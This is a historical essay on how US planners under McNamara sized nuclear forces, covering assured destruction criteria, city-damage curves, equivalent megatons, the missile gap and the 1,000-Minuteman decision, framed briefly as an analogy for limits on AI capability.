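# How much is enough? Assured destruction, strategic sufficiency and the search for a comparable limit on AI capability

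## What were planners asking when they asked "how much is enough"?

The United States and the Soviet Union built more than 70,000 nuclear warheads during the Cold War, and for most of that time American officials argued about how many their own country needed. The weapons were mainly for deterrence, which means persuading an enemy not to attack by making clear that the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain. Too few weapons would not deter a hostile government, and beyond some number, adding more would not deter it further. Planners who asked "how much is enough?" were trying to find that number. The Pentagon's best-known answer, from the 1960s, was assured destruction, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a set share of the attacker's population and industry. Later governments in Washington and Moscow tried other standards. The similar question for AI is whether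 there is a level of capability beyond which its holder would have little reason to want more.

### What survives an attack

A launcher is the missile silo, submarine missile tube or bomber that launches a nuclear weapon, and a warhead is the explosive that reaches the target. A first strike opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive it. Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces, and countervalue means aiming at its cities and industry. Governments that pursue counterforce usually want damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy attack does at home, either through defences or by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch.

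Many writers in the 1950s assumed that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) attacked that assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He worked at the RAND Corporation, which did much of its early research for the US Air Force. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Russia with ten thousand warheads, and a missile for each, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and had concluded that a Russian attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even with each bomber at a separate base, in a shelter that could withstand anything except being inside the crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million.

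Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliating weapon. Its owner must be able to afford it and run it safely in peacetime. It must survive the enemy's attack. Somebody must still be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapon must then reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. A shortfall at any hurdle leaves fewer weapons to clear the rest, so the size of a peacetime arsenal is a poor guide to the size of the retaliation. The useful unit is the delivered warhead, meaning one that survives, works, gets past the defences and explodes on its target.

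The gap between the two counts could be large. Robert McNamara's September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed a force that would have 4,180 weapons on alert in mid-1967. His staff expected that, after a well-executed Soviet surprise attack, 3,028 of them would reach their targets if things went well, 1,508 in the median case, and 638 if everything went badly.

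### Requests without a ceiling

The armed services were poorly placed to say how much was enough. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961), written by two RAND economists who soon went to work for McNamara, compared each service to a college student living on his father's money. The student has no fixed budget, and what he gets depends on what he asks for, so he has little reason to give up the car in order to buy the law books. The paper called the services' method the "requirements approach". Planners took a single intelligence estimate of the future enemy, worked out the hardware "required" to beat it, and presented the result as a necessity whatever it cost. In 1956 Senator Barry Goldwater had urged the Air Force to write down what it wanted and "let the money take care of itself". Under this approach, anyone who questioned a request seemed to be gambling with the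 country's safety, and nobody had to explain what the last ten per cent of a programme added.

The war plan didn't set a limit either. Until 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, planned its own strikes, as did the American commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961), an analysis in March 1960 found that SAC accounted for only about half of the targets firmly scheduled for attack. President Eisenhower ordered a single plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan or SIOP, and gave the work to a staff under SAC's commander. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had argued against this and lost. When the defense secretary assured him that the target list would be small, Burke replied that it would be big.

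The war plan grew to fit the force available. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004), which draws on declassified papers, the alert forces alone would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied states. With enough warning to ready every weapon, the total rose to more than 3,200 weapons on 1,060 targets. The planners used the additional 1,500 or so weapons partly to hit more targets and partly to hit targets harder, raising the average from about 2.4 weapons per target to 3.

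Part of the reason was that a 1959 study for Eisenhower had called for a 90 per cent probability of achieving the intended damage at each target, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). If one weapon has a 60 per cent chance of arriving and doing that damage, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent with two weapons (1 − 0.4²) and just under 94 per cent with three (1 − 0.4³). A 90 per cent rule therefore requires three weapons, though the third adds less than ten percentage points. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that planners wanted 95 per cent for Soviet forces that threatened the United States directly, which on the same assumption requires a fourth weapon. The plan's criteria would have assigned three 80-kiloton bombs to a city the size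 of Nagasaki, which one bomb of about 20 kilotons had wrecked in 1945.

The procedure had no stopping point. New intelligence on Soviet installations lengthened the target lists, and the longer lists raised the Pentagon's stated requirement for warheads, as the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) notes. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the target staff from 1961 to 1963, later said that SAC's habit of planning to destroy the same target several times over "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget" (quoted in Burr, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, 2007). As a Navy man, Johnson was not a neutral witness, but the Joint Chiefs' own figures support his complaint. In June 1961 they told the White House that the full plan would kill some 108 million Soviet citizens, and that an American attack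 launched first would severely damage only about 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces.

### Early estimates, 1957 to 1961

The Navy offered the first definite number. Its new Polaris submarines carried 16 missiles each and were very hard to find. Burke believed that 232 warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union, and 15 submarines could have carried them. But according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, he wanted about 45, with 29 always deployed, so that enough would survive a Soviet attack. Twenty-nine submarines carry 464 missiles, twice the number of warheads he thought he needed to deliver.

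The argument for the small number was an early statement of diminishing returns. A December 1957 report by Rear Admiral Roy M. Johnson's planning group, which Burr (2009) reproduces in *How Much Is Enough?*, held that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. The group wanted the "assured delivery of rather few weapons", a policy the Navy came to call finite deterrence and others called minimum deterrence. Burke also thought that a president whose missiles were safe under the ocean would not need to fire them at the first alarm, whereas bombers on known airfields would invite an attack and put him under pressure to use them before they were lost.

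The idea called the budgets for other forces into question. Early in 1960 defense officials told Maurice Stans, Eisenhower's budget director, that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, which was enough to destroy all of Russia. Stans asked why, in that case, the country needed other missiles, SAC's bombers and overseas bases. He was told this was "someone else's problem".

The Navy was arguing for its own weapon, and some of Burke's staff worried that a later proposal along these lines would look "parochial". But Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff and had no institutional stake in submarines, had supported a similar "finite" list of targets in January 1959. The Air Force had a substantive objection. Lieutenant General David Burchinal argued in 1961 that a force useful only for avenging an attack on American cities would leave the Soviet Union free to attack America's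 allies, since no president would start a war that ended in the loss of those cities. He called finite deterrence "part of a strategy" and "not a whole strategy".

General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, put the requirement at "a few hundred reliable and accurate missiles" plus a shrinking number of bombers in his book *The Uncertain Trumpet* (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). He also had a service interest, because he thought spending on nuclear forces had left the Army short of money, and he wanted that money for conventional troops who could fight the smaller wars that nuclear threats would not prevent. His number was less precise than Burke's, but both men reasoned that a modest force is enough for retaliation if it is safe from attack.

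Analysts with no armed service's interests to defend reached part of the same conclusion, that counterforce alone could not protect the country. The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group finished its Report 50 in December 1960, and a summary went to the White House the following March with Chapla's *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy* (1961). The group compared weapons by how many targets each could destroy per dollar. It also estimated the effect of a US first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of the Soviet Union's fixed missile sites. Without shelters or missile defences, more than 75 per cent of Americans would still die, unless the Soviet Union neglected to build mobile missiles or missiles it could launch on warning.

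Retaliation was much easier. The group found that the services' planned forces, and cheaper ones as well, could strike back powerfully even against a Soviet threat far larger than intelligence predicted. Once a sound basic force was in place, it made little difference which kind of weapon was added next. The Soviet Union could secure the same position, and the group called the result a "nuclear stalemate". It still urged vigorous research into anything that might break the stalemate in America's favour, such as a missile defence that worked. An arsenal that was sufficient in 1964 might therefore become insufficient after a new invention.

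### What one more missile buys

McNamara, a former president of Ford, became defense secretary in January 1961 and brought in civilians who practised systems analysis, the comparison of weapons programmes by their cost and measured effect. Enthoven was one of them, and systems analysis also became the name of the Pentagon office that did the work. Previously, the services had sent up separate requests, and the officials who cut them looked mainly at the current year's budget. The analysts grouped programmes by mission, so that the secretary saw Air Force bombers, Air Force missiles and Navy submarines in one table. They also counted what each would cost to buy and run over five years, since a bomber that looks affordable this year will also need crews, fuel and tanker aircraft. The RAND edition of *How Much Is Enough?*, the book Enthoven later wrote with K. Wayne Smith, covers this budget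 process, called the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System, and the quarrels it caused.

Each year McNamara set out the resulting case in a draft presidential memorandum, which proposed a force and justified it. In the September 1961 memorandum, for example, he put the five-year cost of a wing of B-52 bombers, with its tankers and missiles, at about $1.4 billion. The same money would buy 250 of the new land-based Minuteman missiles in scattered and strengthened silos, or six Polaris submarines. McNamara turned down the extra bombers.

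The analysts cared most about the margin, meaning what the next missile or the next billion dollars would add to the damage. The Air Force and Navy had together asked for about $10 billion more over five years than the $31 billion McNamara recommended. He rejected the difference because it ran into "strongly diminishing returns". His memorandum compared the two forces as they would stand in mid-1967, striking back after a Soviet surprise attack:

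| | McNamara's force | Services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on alert | 4,180 | 5,890 |
| Industrial floor space destroyed in 170 largest cities, median case | 79% | 79% |
| Same, pessimistic case | 68% | 68% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites destroyed, median case | 82% | 97% |
| Same, pessimistic case | 43% | 97% |
| Hardened ICBM sites destroyed, median case | 7% | 25% |

(An ICBM is a land-based missile of intercontinental range, and a hardened site is one built to withstand blast.)

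The 1,710 additional weapons added nothing against cities but a good deal against missile sites, particularly if the war began badly. McNamara thought a bad start improbable, which was a fair reason not to pay for protection against it. But his remark that the larger force added "very little" was accurate for cities and much less so for military targets. Whether the larger force was worth its cost depended on which kind of target planners meant to destroy, and cost comparisons could not decide that.

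The new methods made enemies. The young analysts, nicknamed the Whiz Kids, were telling generals how many weapons to buy, and American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right* describes them as sometimes tactless. Poole's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1969–1972* (2013), records that General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1964, often fought the civilian analysts and usually lost.

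### Between two extremes

McNamara heard both sides of the argument in his first weeks in office. An all-day briefing on Report 50 left him impressed with Polaris, but Burr judges that a RAND briefing on counterforce a few days later impressed him more. By September he had settled on a position between two postures, both of which he had defined in order to reject.

One was minimum deterrence, which he described as a force able to destroy most of Soviet urban society after absorbing an attack, but unable to hit back at Soviet military forces. He objected that deterrence might fail, or war might start by accident, and an American president would then want some means of destroying the remaining Soviet weapons and ending the war on bearable terms. He also argued, much as Burchinal had, that minimum deterrence would weaken the protection of allies. Burr calls this portrayal something of a straw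 man, and Burke had never proposed scrapping every bomber and land-based missile. The objection about allies is harder to dismiss, though Burke's supporters wanted to meet it by spending the savings on conventional forces.

The other extreme was a "full first strike capability", a force so large that it could attack first and leave the Soviet Union unable to do severe damage in return. McNamara thought such a force was almost certainly impossible to achieve. The United States had no prospect of destroying missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack, or enough of a large and well-protected ICBM force, and the Soviet Union could defeat the attempt at relatively low cost. Trying would also risk an arms race, because Soviet leaders would probably find their position intolerable, and it would take money from conventional forces.

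McNamara recommended a force with two jobs. It would strike Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear installations to limit the damage from any follow-up attack, and it would hold a protected reserve able to destroy Soviet cities. His list had 200 urban and industrial aim points for both 1965 and 1967, but the estimate for hardened missile sites, each holding a single missile, rose from between 200 and 500 to between 400 and 1,100. The Soviet government could add missile sites whenever it chose to build more silos, while the number of cities would stay roughly the same.

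## How was the assured destruction level calculated?

In 1961 McNamara wanted a force that could strike Soviet nuclear installations and still threaten Soviet cities. By the summer of 1963 the threat to cities had become his main argument, and that August he justified his missile programme by its capacity for "assured destruction". A White House comment on his draft, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, explains that the phrase meant a high degree of assurance that, even on pessimistic assumptions, the force could kill enough Soviet citizens and destroy enough Soviet industry to make a deliberate first strike irrational.

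In a December 1964 Department of Defense memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara called for a force able to destroy both the Soviet Union and Communist China "as viable societies". The United States had to have this ability in full, and beyond that he would approve more offensive weapons only for what they added to damage limitation.

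A year later McNamara made the requirement even stricter. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he wrote that the United States must have the capability with or without warning, at any time during a nuclear exchange, and "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". His analysts weighed almost everything else in the budget against its cost, but not this requirement, so the level he set mattered a great deal.

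### The percentages and where they came from

The required level of destruction changed several times. In November 1963 the test was whether a second strike could destroy 150 cities, 30 per cent of the Soviet population (68 million people), half of industrial capacity, and the Soviet government and military controls. Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, repeated this test to the president that December in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, which argued for fewer missiles. By December 1964 McNamara was asking for 25 per cent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. He put the 25 per cent at 55 million people, although a quarter of the 240 million in his own tables would be 60 million. The last version, which Enthoven and Smith gave in their book and most later writers quote, was 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry.

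Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, described this history in *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) as a modest downward adjustment. That is right for the population figure, but the industrial figure rose from a half to two-thirds and then returned to a half.

McNamara acknowledged that the percentages were inexact. In 1964 he wrote that the question of how much destruction would deter "cannot be answered precisely", but that it "seems reasonable to assume" destruction at his levels would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He thought damage on that scale would be intolerable to any industrialised nation and so ought to deter. In 1965 he wrote that the government "cannot and need not" state the amount with precision. Enthoven and Smith, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, called the level the secretary's judgment, which the president, Congress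 and "apparently" the general public accepted.

The level rested on a judgment about Soviet leaders, but McNamara offered no evidence about them in the memoranda. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who favours larger nuclear forces, criticises this at length in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (2023). He argues that Soviet leaders valued their own power, armed forces and means of control far above the lives of ordinary citizens, so threatening to kill citizens was the wrong way to deter them. The obvious reply is that no government could expect to keep its power after losing 150 cities and half its factories. Still, the 1963 wording had included the Soviet government and its military controls, which are close to what Payne thinks a deterrent should threaten, and the later percentages left them out.

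The standard also had a purpose inside the Pentagon. In 1996 William Kaufmann, a strategist who had advised McNamara, called it "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. A round number that Congress would accept served that purpose better than a subtle theory of Soviet motives.

Assured destruction was used to decide how many weapons to buy, not how to use them in a war. McNamara told Johnson in 1964 that if deterrence failed, firing the whole force at cities would be a poor use of it, and the war plan continued to include military targets.

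### Working down the list of cities

The calculation began with a list of Soviet cities in order of size. For each point on the list the analysts added up the share of the projected 1970 population, and of industry, in all the cities so far. These are the cumulative figures from the 1964 memorandum:

| Largest Soviet cities | Share of population | Share of industrial capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 25% |
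| 20 | 11.8% | 36% |
| 50 | 18.3% | 52% |
| 100 | 24% | 64% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 69% |
| 200 | 30% | 73% |

Soviet industry was much more concentrated than the population. The ten largest cities held a quarter of the industry but only a twelfth of the people. After the 50 largest, each additional city added very little to either total.

The 1964 requirement, 25 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, falls between the rows for 100 and 150 cities. Elsewhere in the memorandum, McNamara wrote that an attack on "about 150 cities" would put the same shares at risk. The match suggests that the percentages came at least partly from the list, as a description of what an attack on the main cities could do, and that the argument about intolerable punishment came afterwards. The memoranda don't show which came first.

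Next the analysts placed the warheads to kill as many people as possible, assuming that each delivered warhead had a yield of one megaton, the explosive power of a million tons of TNT. One warhead could not destroy a large city, so they estimated that a hundred warheads would kill only about 25 million people in the whole country, although its hundred largest cities had 58.7 million inhabitants.

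A simple model with invented numbers shows how such an allocation works. Suppose that each warhead kills half the people still alive in the city it hits. In a city of two million, the first warhead kills a million people, the second 500,000, the third 250,000 and the fourth 125,000. One warhead on an untouched city of 250,000 also kills 125,000. A planner who wanted to maximise deaths would therefore hit every city of more than 250,000 at least once before sending a fourth warhead to the largest. Each additional warhead generally kills fewer people than the one before, because the big cities have fewer people left and the untouched cities are smaller.

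The United States would quickly have run out of cities worth attacking. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 delivered warheads, it would be attacking places with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. About 100 million of the 240 million Soviet citizens lived outside towns, and American planners could reach them only with fallout, the radioactive dust that the wind carries from an explosion near the ground. The estimates covered immediate deaths and largely ignored mass fires, which later analysts tried to add.

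### Equivalent megatons

Real warheads did not all have a yield of one megaton, so the analysts needed a common unit. Adding up the megatons would exaggerate the effect of large bombs. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the distance at which the blast can knock down a given kind of building grows with the cube root of the yield. The area inside that distance grows with its square, which is the yield to the power two-thirds. This gives the formula for equivalent megatons, where N is the number of warheads and Y is the yield of each one in megatons:

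equivalent megatons = N × Y^(2/3)

A one-megaton warhead counts as one equivalent megaton. An eight-megaton warhead counts as four, because it has eight times the energy but destroys four times the area (8^(2/3) = 4). A warhead of an eighth of a megaton counts as a quarter. Eight of these have the same total yield as a one-megaton bomb but count as two equivalent megatons, which is one reason planners targeting cities liked to divide a missile's payload among several warheads.

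The unit measures only area. It doesn't account for the size of the target, and a very large bomb dropped on a small town has much of its effect on the surrounding fields.

### The curve

McNamara used these figures in his statement to Congress in January 1968, and Enthoven and Smith later published them in *How Much Is Enough?*. The first four columns below are from the book's table. The last two divide each increase by the number of warheads needed to achieve it.

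| Delivered warheads (one-megaton equivalent) | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry | Extra deaths per 100 more warheads | Extra industry per 100 more warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 37 million | 59 points |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 15 million | 13 points |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 11 million | 2 points |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 5.5 million | 0.25 points |
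| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 3.3 million | 0 |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 1.8 million | 0 |

On a graph, these figures rise steeply and then level off. Planners called the level part the flat of the curve, where additional warheads add little destruction. It begins somewhere between 200 and 400 warheads for industry. The curve for deaths has no obvious point where it flattens, and each increase in warheads adds fewer deaths than the one before.

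Officials nevertheless settled on about 400 warheads. In 1964 McNamara wrote that beyond this number "we begin to encounter rapidly diminishing returns". His evidence was an earlier version of the table, in which 400 warheads would kill 68 million people and 800 would kill 94 million. Doubling the attack added about ten percentage points to the share of the population killed and three to the share of industry destroyed. In 1965 he based his cost estimate for the assured destruction force on 400 delivered warheads, and he used the number again in public in 1967.

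A plainer reason for choosing 400 warheads is that this was the smallest attack in the 1964 table that met that year's requirement to kill 25 per cent of the population and destroy two-thirds of industry. The table covered attacks of 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 warheads. Two hundred would have killed 19 per cent of the population and destroyed 65 per cent of industry, while 400 would have killed 28 per cent and destroyed 74 per cent.

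The requirement was later lowered to killing 20 to 25 per cent of the population and destroying half of industry, but the number of warheads did not change. Two hundred warheads would have been enough to meet the lower end of that range, and by interpolation about 290 would have killed 25 per cent of the population.

One argument for the margin was that Soviet leaders could reduce deaths by building fallout shelters for the whole population. The 1964 analysts had calculated that, with shelters, 400 delivered warheads would kill 51 million people, or 21 per cent of the population, instead of 68 million. The damage to industry would be the same, since shelters do not protect factories. The United States would have had to deliver roughly 700 warheads to kill 68 million people despite the shelters. Planning for 400 kept the expected deaths above 20 per cent even if the Soviet Union built the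 shelters.

That argument helps to explain why the number was above 200, but it can't justify choosing 400 over 300 or 500. Another 400 warheads would kill 22 million more people. Planners could call that a small return only if they believed that Soviet leaders willing to lose 74 million citizens would not be deterred by losing 96 million. This belief was reasonable, but the curve could not show that it was true, as Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had pointed out in 1963 when he questioned McNamara's choice of point.

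The shape of the curve also depended on the country under attack. McNamara's staff worked out the same problem from the Soviet side, assuming ten-megaton warheads and the limited shelters that Americans then had:

| Delivered Soviet warheads (ten megatons each) | American deaths | Share of population | Share of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 million | 42% | 39% |
| 200 | 116 million | 55% | 50% |
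| 400 | 143 million | 68% | 61% |
| 800 | 164 million | 78% | 71% |

By the two-thirds formula, a hundred of these warheads come to about 460 equivalent megatons, not far above the American planners' 400. They would kill a much larger share of the American population than 400 one-megaton warheads would kill in the Soviet Union, because Americans were more concentrated in big cities, with 25 per cent living in the ten largest. American industry was also more concentrated in the largest cities than Soviet industry, yet each doubling of the Soviet attack still destroyed about another ten per cent of it. A Soviet official who used McNamara's method to look for the point where industrial damage levelled off would not have found it at 400 warheads or even at 800.

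### What counted as industry

In 1965 the analysts changed their definition of Soviet industrial capacity, which lowered the estimated damage to industry at every size of attack. The earlier figures had combined total industrial output with a separate index of "war support industries". The war industries were in a small number of places, so a few warheads seemed to destroy a large share of the total. The analysts dropped the index and kept total output, which McNamara called a more consistent measure. Estimated deaths rose somewhat for the smaller attacks because the analysts had better data.

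It is hard to say how much the industrial figures fell, because government censors removed the numbers from the declassified memorandum. McNamara did write that a certain number of warheads (that number is also deleted) would destroy half of Soviet industry, and he described a deterrent of about that kind as completely adequate. A year earlier he had wanted to be able to destroy more than two-thirds. The new definition may well explain the lower requirement. If the same warheads destroyed a smaller share of industry under it, keeping the old percentage would have meant asking for a larger force.

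The later figures are not consistent with each other either. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech given in San Francisco in September 1967 to explain the policy to the public, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy "over one-third" of the Soviet population and half of its industry (McNamara, 1967). The January 1968 figures for 400 weapons were 30 per cent and 76 per cent. The weapons in the speech averaged more than a megaton each, which may explain part of the difference in deaths but cannot explain the lower estimate for industry. McNamara may have been giving a cautious round figure for industry. Between 1964 and 1968 the official estimate of the share of Soviet industry that 400 warheads would destroy went from 74 per cent to half and then to 76 per cent, while the plan remained at 400.

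### From 400 warheads to a force

All of these figures concern delivered warheads. To find out how many missiles to buy, the analysts had to work backwards through everything that could go wrong. McNamara listed four rates in 1964. The alert rate is the share of the force that can respond to an order at once. The survival rate is the share of the alert force that is still working after the enemy's attack. Reliability is the probability that a surviving weapon launches, flies to its target and explodes, leaving enemy defences out of account. The penetration rate is the probability that a reliable weapon gets past those defences. For missiles with one warhead each:

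delivered warheads = missiles × alert rate × survival rate × reliability × penetration rate

As an illustration, if 90 per cent of missiles are on alert, 80 per cent of those survive, 80 per cent of the survivors work and 90 per cent of those get through, about 52 per cent of the force arrives, and delivering 400 warheads takes about 770 missiles. Lowering each rate by ten percentage points cuts the share that arrives to 31 per cent and raises the requirement to nearly 1,280 missiles. Because the rates multiply, four fairly small changes together add about 500 missiles.

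McNamara's 1961 estimates for the weapons on alert varied more widely than that. He estimated that 72 per cent would arrive in the good case, 36 per cent in the median case and 15 per cent in the bad case. At those rates, delivering 400 warheads would require about 550, 1,100 or 2,700 weapons on alert. The choice of planning case could therefore affect the size of the force more than the choice between 200 and 400 delivered warheads.

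Planners had to measure the force under the worst conditions of war "that can be reasonably postulated", according to the Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of McNamara's statements. McNamara repeated the principle in San Francisco, where he spoke of assuming "a worst plausible case". The choice of assumptions greatly affected the estimates. In the November 1963 figures that Gordon passed to Johnson, the force planned for 1969, excluding Minuteman missiles, would kill 115 million Soviet citizens on expected factors and 40 million on pessimistic ones.

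For the 1964 memorandum the analysts also worked out how large each type of force would have to be if it had to attack the 150 cities alone. They did this for the Soviet defences of the time and again for stronger ones:

| Force used alone | Needed against existing defences | Five-year cost | Needed against stronger defences | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | 540 launchers | $2.6 billion | 950 launchers | $4.5 billion |
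| Polaris | 640 missiles | $4.0 billion | 10 more submarines and an improved missile | $6.2 billion |
| B-52 bombers with a new short-range missile | 160 aircraft | $1.8 billion | 500 aircraft | $5.4 billion |
| The Air Force's proposed new bomber | 100 aircraft | $6.0–7.2 billion | 350 aircraft | $16–18 billion |

For Minuteman, the harder case assumed a missile defence around 15 Soviet cities and an attack on the silos by 300 Soviet missiles. For the bombers, it assumed much better air defences and that only half of the new bombers would be on alert. The B-52s were the cheapest choice against existing defences, but their cost tripled in the harder case, while the cost of the missiles rose by half to three-quarters. The proposed new bomber was the most expensive in both cases, and McNamara refused to approve it.

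In 1965 he looked at the same uncertainty in another way and asked what it would cost to insure against missiles that performed worse than expected. Suppose that they achieve only a fraction f of their expected effectiveness. Buying more of the same missiles means buying 1/f times as many, so if the original force costs C, the extra cost is C × (1/f − 1). McNamara's figures fit this formula closely with C at $3 billion:

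| Missile effectiveness, as a share of the expected value | Extra missiles | Extra B-52s |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 60% | $2.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 40% | $4.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 20% | $12.0 billion | $5.3 billion |

The cost of insuring with extra missiles climbs steeply because they would have the same fault as the originals. Bombers would not share the fault and have to cover only the targets that the missiles fail to hit, so their cost rises in a straight line. McNamara concluded that bombers were the better insurance only if missiles turned out to be less than about half as effective as expected, which he thought unlikely.

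As insurance, McNamara's staff wanted land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McNamara applied this standard to bombers when he prepared the fiscal year 1968 budget. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he proposed keeping fewer of them on alert, which he expected to save $200–400 million a year, and assured Johnson that the surviving aircraft could still meet the "entire Assured Destruction payload requirement". If all three types of weapon worked, the United States would deliver about 1,200 equivalent megatons. In Enthoven and Smith's table, going from 400 to 1,200 raises the share of the population killed by 14 percentage points and the share of industry destroyed by one.

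The force that Congress had authorised by the end of 1964 was already about that large without the bombers. McNamara's staff calculated that after a Soviet first strike, under the most likely planning factors, the missiles alone could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 per cent of industry. Interpolating in the 1964 table gives about 1,100 delivered warheads for that level of damage. Sending the bombers as well would deliver about 600 more weapons, mostly against towns of 10,000 to 20,000 people, and add 10 to 15 million deaths and one or two percentage points of industrial damage.

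## Why did the United States build 1,000 Minuteman missiles?

McNamara recommended a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles in September 1961. He did not make assured destruction the test of the force until August 1963, so the test cannot have produced the number. It is harder to say whether he later changed the force to fit the test or the reverse, because both kept changing. By August 1963 he had raised the goal to 1,300 missiles and then cut it to 1,200. By 1966 it was back at 1,000, where it stayed.

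Kennedy's administration had inherited a smaller plan. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Eisenhower's officials aimed to have 540 Minutemen by mid-1964 and had authorised 19 Polaris submarines. McNamara's goal for mid-1964 was only slightly higher, at 600 Minutemen, but he planned to add more than 100 a year after that until 1967, and he wanted 41 submarines.

### The missile gap

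In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts could monitor the missile tests, but they could not see into the factories or search so large a country for launch sites. They would have preferred to give no numbers at all. Defence planners needed some, so they gave them, and over four years the numbers collapsed:

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers ready by about mid-1961 |
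|---|---|
| December 1957, all agencies | possibly 500 |
| 1960, Air Force | 200 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1961, all agencies, before the September revision | 50–100 |
| September 1961, all agencies | 10–25 |

The 1957 figure is from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the three rival figures for 1960 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The State Department has published the paper that gives the range of 50 to 100, which its drafters already thought "probably too high". The last row is from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and even that figure proved somewhat high. The agencies disagreed more about later years. For mid-1963 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

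The CIA's history explains the mistake mainly by the lack of evidence. Analysts reasoned that failing to find launch sites did not mean there were none. They assumed that Soviet leaders valued ICBMs highly and would use their capacity to build them at a steady rate. American intelligence later concluded that Moscow had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, adds another cause in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, which people then compared with the number the United States planned to build.

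The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, and its estimates of that threat were consistently the highest, though McNamara later said its officers had made them in good faith. Senator Kennedy also stood to gain, and in his 1960 presidential campaign he spoke of "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival" (Reeves, *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*).

A few weeks into the Kennedy administration, McNamara told reporters, in a meeting he believed was off the record, that there was a missile gap in America's favour. Kennedy read the story the next morning and telephoned him to ask what the hell it was. Republicans, perhaps joking, called for the election to be held again. In an interview for WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the United States had roughly 6,000 strategic warheads, mostly on bombers, and the Soviet Union had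 about 300.

The build-up began before there was firm intelligence on the Soviet force, which came in June and especially September 1961. In February McNamara had asked for money to finish five Polaris submarines ten months early and to double the capacity for producing Minutemen. When he recommended 1,000 Minutemen in September, he put the current Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers. Even on the Air Force's most pessimistic estimate, he said, each country would have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, and the United States would be well ahead in everything else. About 600 of the American ICBMs would be Minutemen already on order. He wanted the other 400 Minutemen to counter a Soviet force that might exist in 1967.

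### The White House objection

Kennedy's staff thought this was too many. Carl Kaysen, who worked for the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, went through the figures with Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser. They concluded that the request was "at least twice too high", as Kaysen recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. They would have bought 500 or 600 Minutemen and between half and two-thirds of the submarines. Kaysen said that fewer weapons could do enough damage after a Soviet first strike to deter one, and that the Soviet force had turned out to be much smaller than expected, so there were fewer targets for damage limitation.

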